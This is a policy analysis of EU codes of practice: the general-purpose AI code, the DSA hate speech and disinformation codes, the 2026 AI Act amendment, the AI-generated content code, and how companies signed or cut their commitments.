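During training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. If a test shows that the model has suddenly become better at finding software flaws, the company may have to test it more thoroughly or begin a full assessment early.

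It must in any case complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. This has four steps:

1. The company identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for each, such as a criminal group using the model to attack hospitals.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and outside information such as past incidents and what competing models can do.
3. It compares the results with its tiers and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
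4. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again from the first step.

The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies the Commission on 1 August and plans to release the model on 1 October, these deadlines fall on 29 August and 17 September, so it must confirm the framework by 29 August. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

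After release, the company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think it is no longer adequate, such as a near miss involving a similar model. The company must also record each time it fails to follow the framework, and why. If it might fail again, it needs a plan to prevent this.

A regulator could learn a great deal from this, but the company sets its own tiers and makes the decision in the third step. A reckless company could define "acceptable" loosely and still follow the procedure. The main protection is that the company must justify its criteria in a document the AI Office can read, and its framework must be "state-of-the-art". Officials could compare the framework with those of other companies and challenge an obvious outlier, but they would need enough technical staff, which Prović lists among the AI Office's main challenges.

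Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that leaving this much discretion to providers, and involving industry in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But they also find that the code requires extensive protection against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little.

### Civil society: privileged access and a weaker text

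The best-known complaint about the process came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying. In April 2025, as Torchio and Goodger recount, it reported that industry had privileged access through meetings with the Commission and the separate workshops. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that other groups were happier with how open the process was but struggled to keep up with its speed and technical detail.

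There are decent arguments for the workshops. Only providers could sign the code, and they know things about their models that nobody else does. Article 56 also gives providers a more prominent role than other participants. Peukert defends the workshops on these grounds and adds that the chairs could meet any other participant who asked.

These are good reasons to consult companies closely, but they do not explain why the discussions had to be so private. If a company said that a test would cost too much, an academic who had run a similar test could have corrected the claim, but only if they knew about it. The offer of separate meetings was also more useful to organisations with the staff to follow up on it.

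The chairs did respond to some extent. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions their plan for extra workshops with civil society and with companies that build on the models. But the announcement came in March 2025, five months after the providers' first workshop and at the start of what was supposed to be the last drafting round.

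Civil society groups also thought the text had become weaker. Torchio and Goodger agree that the drafters made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months. For example, the second draft had a whole commitment on protecting whistleblowers, but the final code mainly refers to an existing EU directive, which Prović thinks probably would not cover employees in the United States. This is a real loss because several of the leading developers are American.

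Other criticisms in the brief are less convincing. Commitment 1 still requires companies to assess whether their frameworks are adequate and to test their models during training, although Torchio and Goodger write that the final code removed adequacy assessments for providers and has no safeguards during a model's development. They make a stronger, narrower complaint that a company does not have to give the AI Office its full report on a model until release, so officials may learn about a dangerous capability too late to act before then.

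A defence of the safety chapter, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, admits to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but calls the result the best framework of its kind. Not all the changes favoured the companies. The final code kept external evaluations of new models, except those similarly safe to models already assessed, and turned the optional list of extra risks into a compulsory analysis.

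It is hard to tell which concessions resulted from lobbying, because the process became less open just as the text was being settled. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups described a distinct lack of transparency from around the third draft. The public saw no new version for four months after that draft. Torchio and Goodger still judge that the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully.

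### Industry: overreach

Companies mostly had the opposite complaint. According to Chatham House, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code's "over-reach" would stifle work on the most advanced models in Europe. Kent Walker of Google worried that the code might slow AI in Europe but committed his company to signing. In early July 2025, the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act and the code. The US administration was also pressing the EU to change course.

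The objection has some basis in the Act's text. Article 55 does not mention forecasts of future capabilities or yearly reviews of a company's procedures, but the code requires both. Some independent experts also thought the code went too far beyond the Act.

But a code that only repeated the statute would not have helped companies work out how to comply. Prović points out that the safety framework resembles policies that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already written for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists frameworks from five American developers, including Meta, which published version 1.1 of its framework four days after the code came out. Meta can't have objected to the basic idea of a safety framework, though it may reasonably have disliked having officials oversee its framework.

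A company that finds the code excessive can also decline to sign it. Chatham House notes that many companies complained and then signed, which suggests they found the burden tolerable, or at least better than the alternative.

### Scholars: who is responsible for the text?

Peukert criticizes the process for leaving accountability unclear. The chairs wrote the code, the providers influenced it and decided whether to sign, and the Commission and the AI Board decided whether it was adequate. No one controlled all three steps, and nobody held a formal vote. If a rule turns out to be harmful, each of them can blame the others, and voters cannot remove the chairs.

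He considers the official assessments the strongest answer to this, because the Commission and the member states represented on the AI Board took responsibility for the text when they endorsed it, whoever had drafted it. This is fair as far as formal responsibility goes. But the two bodies had only about three weeks between the code's publication and the date the duties began to apply, so rejecting it would have left companies without guidance just when they needed it.

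Prović makes a broader case for the method, citing surveys in which 82% of American voters thought technology executives could not regulate themselves and 63% thought regulators did not understand new technologies well enough. She suggests that independent experts who weigh comments from a large and varied group might earn more trust than either. Participation fees can also exclude small organisations from traditional standards bodies. She acknowledges the danger of tokenism, in which an organiser invites many people but listens to few. The surveys show dissatisfaction with the alternatives, and the code does not bind the voters surveyed.

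The public cannot easily check how well the chairs listened, because all 13 had to sign a declaration that prevents them from revealing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Some confidentiality probably helped, since companies are more willing to discuss weaknesses in their security if they don't expect them to be made public. It is less clear why the chairs should need permission to explain their decision to drop the performance indicators.

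Chatham House has suggested that the AI Office and the chairs publish a report on their difficult choices, including which meetings should have been open and how they dealt with lobbying. The AI Office could authorise the report at any time, but it would be most useful before the next revision of the code.

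## Endorsement and signature of both codes, 2025

In 2025, the Commission accepted the revised hate speech code as a DSA code on 20 January and the disinformation code on 13 February, then found the GPAI Code adequate on 1 August. Each time, the board of national representatives for the relevant law made its own assessment and agreed. These decisions covered the texts of the codes, not how much each company had promised. Microsoft, for example, had dropped more than half of the measures it had accepted under the disinformation code shortly before the Commission endorsed it.

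### What the officials tested

The signatories of the hate speech code proposed a revised text in April 2024 and agreed two months later to an assessment under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct* (2025) applies the criteria in Article 45, which include clear objectives, performance indicators and attention to citizens' interests.

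The revised code has five commitments, on clear terms and conditions, the speed of reviewing notices, monitoring, cooperation with civil society, and educational programmes. Once a year, monitoring reporters test the platforms by sending them notices for up to 30 working days.

According to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025), officials encouraged signatories to report what their measures achieved, what role recommender systems played, and how widely illegal posts spread before removal. They also wanted figures for each country by type of hatred, such as race or sexual orientation, but they accepted the code without any of this information. These requests are more revealing than the tests, because a platform could review every notice within a day and still have shown an illegal post to a million people first.

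The signatories of the disinformation code asked for an assessment in October 2024, as Hermanns (2025) reports in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services concluded that the code met the same conditions. *Discover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (disinfocode.eu) mentions only technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble since 2022.

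In *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the European Commission again made requests of signatories. It asked them to finish the Rapid Response System, through which fact-checkers and civil society groups alert platforms to urgent threats around elections, and to extend it to all national elections and crises. It also asked for data to fill gaps in the platforms' reports and to improve the EU-wide structural indicators, which it had first requested almost four years earlier but still lacked the data to measure properly.

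The conversion took effect on 1 July 2025, so that auditors could check the code's commitments as part of the DSA's annual audits. According to the Commission, "full adherence" to the code may count as an appropriate way for a very large platform to reduce its systemic risks. It is unclear whether a platform that has accepted fewer than half of the measures can meet that standard. If the platform only has to keep the promises it made, it could qualify by promising little. If it has to accept every relevant commitment, as the code's preamble expects, some of the largest signatories would probably fall short.

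For the GPAI Code, officials had to answer a narrower question: whether it covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. One day before those duties began to apply, the Commission concluded that it did, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Digital Policy Alert notes that the code remains subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible changes.

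A positive assessment had a more definite effect under the AI Act than under the DSA. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance once the AI Office and the AI Board find it adequate. The Commission also settled, at least in its own practice, the doubt about what the AI Act means by "an approved code" by treating a positive adequacy assessment as enough.

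However, several leading developers agreed to sign the code before officials had found it adequate, because the Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August. Google announced its decision on 30 July, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, followed a day later. Rejecting a code that these companies had just agreed to sign would have been awkward for the Commission, which makes the assessment a weaker check than it appears.

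### How platforms cut their disinformation commitments

Before the disinformation code became a DSA code, the large platforms revised their subscription documents. The Commission published the new versions on 22 January 2025, three weeks before it endorsed the code. Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group that signed the code in 2023, compared them with the 2022 versions for 11 services belonging to four companies.

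The group added four stand-alone commitments to the code's 128 measures, which gave 132 items that a service could accept. It then counted how many each service had accepted in each year, so an item that Meta accepted for both Facebook and Instagram counts twice. Adding up its figures by company gives these totals:

| Company | Services counted | Items accepted in 2022 | Items accepted in 2025 | Change |
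|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 11 services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The average service accepted 53 items, down from 77. No service is likely to accept all 132, because some apply only to fact-checkers or researchers, and others make little sense for a search engine or messaging app.

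This count weights every item equally, which could exaggerate the damage. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped all their commitments on political advertising because they had banned political ads or, in Google's case, were about to stop them in the EU. Without the political advertising commitments, the average still falls by about 28%.

The count also understates the change because many of the items concern the running of the code itself, such as its monitoring, Transparency Centre and task-force, and platforms kept most of these. If these items are left out, the average number accepted per service fell by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. By 2025, more than half of the items the average service had accepted concerned administration and reporting, and the rest concerned action against disinformation.

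Even the cuts to the political advertising commitments are debatable. Democracy Reporting International points out that a platform with a ban must still decide which ads are political, and the code had committed signatories to work towards a common definition. The group's research found that political actors had got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok did say it would try to keep publishing figures on how it enforced the ban.

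Platforms made the deepest cuts in support for fact-checkers, where the average fell by 64%. YouTube, Google Search, LinkedIn and Bing dropped all of these measures. Google said they were not relevant or practicable and that it had other tools to help users judge accuracy, but its subscription document did not name them. Microsoft considered the measures disproportionate to its risks. That position is hard to reconcile with LinkedIn's 2024 risk assessment, which rated election misinformation and related risks as "high" and mentioned work with external fact-checkers among its safeguards.

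Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram, but warned that it would keep reviewing them. Mark Zuckerberg had announced on 7 January that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. TikTok kept some measures on the condition that similar services did the same, so if Meta later withdrew, TikTok could drop those measures too.

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok also withdrew from measures under Commitment 21, the source of the figures on how often users in each country see fact-checks. A Slovak regulator tracking those figures over time, for example, could no longer count on getting them. All four companies abandoned Commitment 27, which would have had them help develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers seeking access to data. The European Digital Media Observatory had already made progress on setting up such a body.

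LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several commitments on helping users, and argued that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague. This fits the incentive DSA audits give platforms to accept fewer commitments. Democracy Reporting International replies that the code's detailed indicators make the code easier to audit than the DSA itself. That seems right, but it may not reassure platforms, because precise commitments also make breaches easier to find.

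Politics may also have contributed, since a new US administration was taking office and many people expected it to press the EU for weaker digital rules. The subscription documents cannot show how much weight each company gave to politics and to the coming audits.

The code had grown from 34 signatories in June 2022 to 42 when the Commission endorsed it, but most of what it could achieve depended on the companies that were cutting their commitments.

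### Who signed the GPAI Code

The GPAI Code had 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In a Reuters report reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry. Microsoft had made the largest cuts under the disinformation code six months earlier, but it accepted the whole of the AI code.

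Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet reported. He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

Kaplan's point about scope has some basis, because the code adds forecasts and yearly reviews to the Act. His point about uncertainty is harder to follow, because a company that refuses the code has no agreed text to support its case. Meta may reasonably have worried about how the Commission would interpret the commitments, or that breaking one could lead to a higher fine, but refusing to sign leaves it with a different uncertainty.

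xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes its explanation, which was that the other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". So xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and refused the two shorter ones.

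The list of signatories later grew slightly and then shrank. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories, with xAI listed separately. By 1 August, the Commission listed 21. Eight small firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta was new. The Commission gave no reason on its page. The firms may have withdrawn, or officials may have decided that these firms did not provide general-purpose models.

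These departures probably made little practical difference, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remained. In September 2026 the European Commission still listed the same 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Meta was still not on the list, nor were large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The code therefore covered most of the leading American developers but not some of the most important providers of open models.

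### What it costs to leave something out

Signatories of the disinformation code can choose which measures to sign up to for each of their services, while signatories of the GPAI Code choose which chapters to sign. The DSA does not require codes to let signatories choose individual measures. Signatories of the hate speech code, which is also a DSA code, share the same five commitments.

A platform that dislikes one measure of the disinformation code can give a reason, leave that measure out and keep the rest. In 2025, YouTube and Google Search both dropped the promise to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems in their transparency reports. The DSA still requires both services to reduce any systemic risks that these systems create. But their auditors no longer have that promise to check, and the services lose only whatever evidence the measure would have provided.

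An AI company that objects to one copyright measure, such as the contact point for complaints, has a harder decision because it cannot drop that measure and sign the rest of the chapter. If it refuses the chapter, it must show by alternative adequate means that its whole copyright policy complies with the law, including the parts of the code it agrees with. It can still rely on the other chapters.

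The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the general-purpose AI code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the AI Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the code, so a company that refused to sign because it disliked the text might still have to review it in detail. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information, and for access to test their models, because officials know less about their methods. For signatories, the Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code.

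The Commission sets out these expectations in guidance. The Act does not mention a gap analysis, so a company could try to prove compliance another way. But most companies would probably do the analysis, because the Commission decides whether their evidence is adequate.

The DSA has no similar procedure for a platform that drops a measure. Article 35 does not require platforms to show that replacement measures are at least as effective, though Democracy Reporting International believes that platforms must do so.

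Choosing by chapter also makes refusals much easier for the public to see. The Commission can describe xAI's position in one sentence, while outsiders had to compare two sets of documents for 11 services to find out what the platforms had dropped. However, a company with one serious objection may refuse an entire chapter, and the public then loses the company's commitment to the rest of it.

Signatories can withdraw from either code at any time. The Commission also plans to invite GPAI signatories to sign any updated version, which would let them drop a chapter. The platforms reduced their commitments at a similar point, when the legal status of their code was about to change.

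### Google, Meta, and X with xAI

Three corporate groups that run both very large platforms and general-purpose AI models made different choices. X and xAI are both Elon Musk's companies.

| | Google | Meta | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech code | YouTube | Facebook, Instagram | X |
| Disinformation code | Part, for Search, YouTube and advertising | Part, for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger | Not signed |
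| GPAI Code, transparency | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| GPAI Code, copyright | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| GPAI Code, safety and security | Signed | Not signed | Signed by xAI |

Google can use the GPAI Code to demonstrate compliance with all the duties it covers, and the AI Office will mainly check whether Google follows the code's three chapters. Google signed the code despite reservations. Kroet reported that Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, complained about departures from EU copyright law and steps that could slow approvals. Under the disinformation code, Google left out the measures it disliked.

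Under the DSA, auditors can check YouTube and Search against the measures that Google accepted, but these no longer include any on supporting fact-checkers. If the Commission asks how Google limits the harm from false claims about an election, Google will have to show that its other tools work. It could present data on how often people use them and whether those people share fewer false claims afterwards, since a list of features alone would not be very convincing.

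Meta kept a larger share of its disinformation commitments than the other three companies but rejected the whole GPAI Code. It must therefore show by its own methods that it has adequate documentation for its AI models and a lawful copyright policy. For any model with systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, Meta must also justify its testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Its published safety framework is an obvious starting point, but the AI Office could ask about every difference between that framework and the code. Models that Meta put on the market before August 2025 have a later deadline.

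For its platforms, Meta can point to its remaining commitments and to audits of them. If it replaced fact-checking in the EU with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections, it would instead have to show that the notes reduced its risks well enough. Democracy Reporting International doubts that they would without fact-checkers to supply accurate context, and warns that users could manipulate the notes.

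X stayed in the hate speech code but had left the disinformation code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* calls X the "notable exception" among the major platforms. X can offer its record on hate speech notices as evidence that it deals with illegal content. On disinformation, its auditors have no code commitments to check, so they must judge its measures directly against Article 35. If the Commission invited X back, an unexplained refusal could count against X.

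xAI can rely on the GPAI Code for its safety duties but must prove compliance on transparency and copyright in its own way. It must still document its models, but it can choose its own format. On copyright, it must show that it has a policy for identifying and respecting rights holders' opt-outs, even though it rejects the code's version of one.

xAI's signature does little for X under the DSA. Grok is available on X, and a model that xAI had tested properly for help with weapons or cyberattacks could still produce false claims about an election that spread quickly on the platform. The safety chapter might provide useful evidence about the model, but X would have to show separately that it had reduced the risks of its own service.

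## The 2026 amendment, the second AI code and the missing standards

A year after the Commission found the GPAI Code adequate, the European Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act. The amendment was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Most of the amendment concerns matters other than codes of practice. For example, it postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Two of its points changed the rules on codes of practice and removed the only power that might have extended the GPAI Code to companies that refused to sign it.

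### What the amendment changed

The 2024 text allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The amendment deleted this power. Recital 41 states that the Commission should set EU-wide conditions in this way only where strictly necessary. Codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity", so they don't need formal approval.

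The legislators treated it as a known fact that signatories already had no presumption, and used this as a reason to delete something else. This supports the view that codes had never created a presumption under the 2024 wording either.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows what changed for the GPAI Code and what stayed the same:

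| | 2024 text | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether the code is adequate | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion |
| Approval by implementing act, with general validity | Possible | Removed |
| Binding common rules if the code is inadequate | Possible | Still possible |
| Burden on a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard | Must show alternative adequate means | Unchanged |
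| Time limit on relying on the code | Until a harmonised standard is published | Unchanged |

With the change in the first row, the member states on the AI Board now only give an opinion, which the Commission must take very seriously but could presumably reject. They also lost their say over general validity. The amendment therefore left the Commission with more control over whether a code passes, even though it also took a power away from the Commission. The Board still shares the task of monitoring whether a code achieves its objectives.

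The Commission keeps its fallback power to impose common rules for both kinds of AI Act code. For general-purpose models, the power is in Article 56(9), which the amendment did not change. The Commission can no longer use it on the ground that no code was finished by 2 August 2025, because the chairs finished the GPAI Code that July. It could still use the power if it assessed a revised code and found it too weak. The article applies the August 2025 date only to finishing the code, though a company might argue that the date limits this second ground too.

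Article 50(7) gives the Commission a similar power for codes on AI-generated content. The amendment rewrote this paragraph but kept the Commission's right to adopt common rules if it considers a code inadequate, and it sets no date for doing so. In both cases, the Commission must still submit its draft to a committee of member-state representatives.

### Approval and refusal after the amendment

The amendment largely settles the doubt about the word "approved". Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice" to show alternative adequate means, and the amendment did not correct the phrase. But Recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on codes that officials have assessed as adequate. Codes can also no longer receive any other kind of approval, so if "approved" still meant approved by an implementing act, no code could qualify.

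The drafting is still careless. The Official Journal version refers to providers' right to rely on codes under "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)", but Article 54(2) deals with the representatives that non-EU providers must appoint in the EU. The legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2), which covers models with systemic risk. A court would probably recognise the mistake, but it occurs in the sentence that was meant to clarify the position.

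The amendment removes a risk for companies that refuse to sign, though it is unclear how large that risk was. Meta, for example, had rejected the whole GPAI Code. If the Commission had given the code general validity, officials might have argued that its measures set the standard for everyone, including Meta. Meta would have replied that the code was still voluntary.

The fallback power is a poor substitute because the Commission would first have to find the code inadequate, which would also undermine the position of every company that had signed and followed it. The Commission therefore cannot use the power to extend an adequate code to companies that refused to sign. The pressure on those companies comes from having to prove compliance another way and from the extra questions the AI Office may ask.

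The AI Act has moved closer to the DSA in this respect. Neither law now lets the Commission make a voluntary code binding on non-signatories, and both have a recital against treating adherence as proof of compliance. But unlike the DSA, the AI Act still gives providers a right, in its articles, to rely on an adequate code, and still requires the Commission to consider their code commitments when it sets a fine. The two laws have moved apart on who assesses codes, because the European Board for Digital Services still assesses DSA codes together with the Commission.

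### Still no standards for general-purpose models

The GPAI Code was meant to fill a gap until harmonised standards arrived. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models. A harmonised standard starts with such a request, so the official process had not begun.

The AI Act expects the Commission to request standards on high-risk systems and, "as applicable", on the duties of general-purpose model providers, under Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The phrase "as applicable" gives the Commission some room to wait. The 2026 amendment added another duty to request standards "without undue delay", but only for the high-risk rules and related product laws.

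The delay appears deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in November that the Commission wanted to test the GPAI Code first and base later standards on what it learned. He warned that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

Waiting is defensible because methods for testing the most capable models change quickly, and a standard that fixed today's methods might be out of date by the time it was finished. Experience with the code could also show which measures belong in a standard. But the longer the Commission waits, the longer companies must work without a presumption of conformity, however carefully they follow the code.

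The record on high-risk systems suggests that 2030 is a realistic estimate. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards for these systems in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one in August. The first standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, about three years and five months after the request. If the Commission asked for standards on general-purpose models in January 2027 and the first one took as long, it would appear in mid-2030.

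A shortage of experts does not seem to fully explain the missing standards. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), more than 1,000 experts contribute to the AI standards through five working groups and national standards bodies. The request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and the standards depend on one another.

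The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations contribute, and allow companies to use interim results to support their claims of conformity. Using interim results could help AI providers, who might get some benefit from a standard before it is final. However, this was only a proposal in October 2026, and even a four-year wait from early 2027 would end in 2031.

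### What a standard would do to the code

A new standard published by CEN and CENELEC would create a presumption only once a reference to it appeared in the Official Journal. The European Commission first reviews the finished standard and has the reference published if the standard accurately reflects the law.

This two-step process makes the Act's time limit ambiguous. Providers may rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", a phrase the amendment left unchanged. Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish a standard for testing dangerous capabilities in June 2030, and the Commission takes until December to review it and publish its reference in the Official Journal. If "published" means the June date, providers would lose the right to rely on the code's testing measures six months before the standard could give them a presumption of conformity. It makes much more sense to count from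 the Official Journal reference, since the legislators can hardly have wanted a period in which providers could rely on neither the code nor the standard.

Once the reference appeared, a provider that followed the standard would get the presumption for its testing duties. Another provider could keep using the code's methods, but would be wise to prepare a separate explanation of why those methods satisfy the Act. On the more sensible reading of the time limit, both providers could still rely on the code for subjects the standard did not cover, such as copyright.

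The code would probably shrink or change instead of disappearing. Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes, "in particular in light of emerging standards". That requirement would be unnecessary if the first standard ended the whole code. The AI Office could ask for the testing measures to be aligned with the standard and leave the rest alone.

Replacing parts of the code with standards would bring more legal certainty, but perhaps less openness. Anyone could read three drafts of the GPAI Code. The experts who write standards join through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend their meetings without drafting the text. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency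 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerned AI standards in general, but the same bodies would probably write the standards for general-purpose models. It would be odd to give a text stronger legal effect while making its drafting harder for the public to follow.

### A second code, on AI-generated content

The AI Office had meanwhile used independent experts to write a second code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which gives some idea of whether the method can work more than once. This code concerns Article 50 of the AI Act. Most of that article applies to a much wider range of organisations than the duties for general-purpose models do.

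Article 50(2) requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations and people who use such systems professionally, to disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. A newspaper does not have to label an AI-written article about an election if an editor has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

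These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

Six experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), compared with 13 for the GPAI Code. Its title page lists the six as a chair and two vice-chairs for each of two working groups. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on marking and detection, and Anja Bechmann chaired the other. The AI Office again ran the process and collected comments from participants.

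The second draft came out on 5 March 2026. The chairs wrote that they wanted to share their thinking "as early as possible" and asked participants and observers for written comments by 30 March (European Commission, 2026). That allowed 25 days, compared with two weeks for the first draft of the GPAI Code. But the chairs planned for the next version to be the final one, and it appeared on 10 June, more than ten weeks after comments closed. As with the GPAI Code, the public had no draft to discuss while the experts settled the text.

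The second code was better timed than the GPAI Code, which missed its legal deadline and came out 23 days before the duties it covered began to apply. The second code came out 53 days before its duties applied, roughly when people following the process expected it. That still left little time to build a new marking system, although the transitional period helped companies with existing products.

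### Who signed the second code

Companies could sign from 10 June, and the European Commission set a deadline of 27 July for those that wanted to be on the first public list. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By comparison, the GPAI Code began with 26 full signatories, plus xAI for one chapter.

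The second code has one section for providers and another for deployers, and organisations sign whichever applies to them. Of the 266 signatories in November, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 must have signed both and 163 only the section for deployers. Those 163 include advertising agencies, local news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Seven companies trading as McCann and seven trading as Universal Media, all in south-eastern Europe, signed separately.

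The total is therefore a poor measure of how much AI-generated content the code covers. One signature from a large image-generator company could matter more than a hundred from small agencies. Some signatories of the first section may not have duties under Article 50(2), because companies that sell detection tools or provide only the underlying models could also sign it. Amazon and xAI were missing from the November list, although both had signed at least part of the GPAI Code. Adobe and Midjourney, which make widely used image generators, were also missing.

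Meta had refused the GPAI Code a year earlier, but it signed the provider section of this second code, which independent experts had also written under the AI Act. This suggests that in 2025 Meta objected more to the GPAI Code's content, or to the duties behind it, than to how the experts had drafted it. Signing the second code also required less of Meta, because a promise to mark synthetic images does not involve giving officials a detailed account of how the company tests its most capable models.

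### A weaker legal basis, and a stronger promise

The second code gives its signatories less legal benefit than the GPAI Code does. Article 50 does not expressly allow companies to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, nor does it expressly require others to show alternative adequate means. Under the article, the Commission assesses whether adherence to the code is "adequate to ensure compliance" with the marking and disclosure duties. Both the Commission and the AI Board have found that it is.

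This finding is not a presumption of conformity, though a company could easily mistake it for one. The Commission's page on signatories makes the mistake more likely by describing the code as a "legally certain pathway to guarantee and demonstrate compliance". Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment rules out a presumption for codes under Article 50(7) and for the GPAI Code. If a company follows the code's marking measures but its marks disappear whenever users compress a video, an authority could still ask whether its method is as robust as Article 50(2) requires.

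The European Commission does say in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that, for signatories, it will focus on monitoring adherence to the code. This helps a company know what an inspector will ask for first, but it is enforcement policy, which the Commission could change much more easily than the Act. Although independent experts wrote the second code, it is therefore closer in legal effect to a DSA code than the GPAI Code is.

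The Commission also planned two task forces in which signatories would share good practice and report on how the measures were working. The disinformation code already has a permanent task force, to which its negotiators left some difficult decisions about indicators. The new task forces might improve the marking methods, but they could also give signatories a place to argue for easier ones.

With the second code, the AI Office showed that it can repeat the independent-chair method with a smaller team, keep roughly to a timetable and attract most of the leading AI developers. But this was an easier test than the next full revision of the GPAI Code's safety chapter will be. Few companies object in principle to telling people that an image is artificial, and the drafters did not have to decide how dangerous a model may be before its developer must withhold it.

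## Checking adherence, July 2025 to December 2026

Platforms and AI companies both have to show how they follow their codes, but to different audiences. A very large platform publishes regular reports and pays an outside auditor to check its code commitments once a year. An AI company sends most of its evidence to the AI Office, and the public sees much less of it. The first DSA audits of code commitments came out in late 2025, while the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

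### What the platforms report

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok published their first reports since the disinformation code became a DSA code. The reports cover July to December 2025 and, according to the Commission's notice on the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, have separate chapters on elections and on crises such as the war in Ukraine.

Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* points out that the Commission's notice announcing the reports does not assess whether the platforms did enough. Outsiders have to judge this from the reports themselves, which is difficult.

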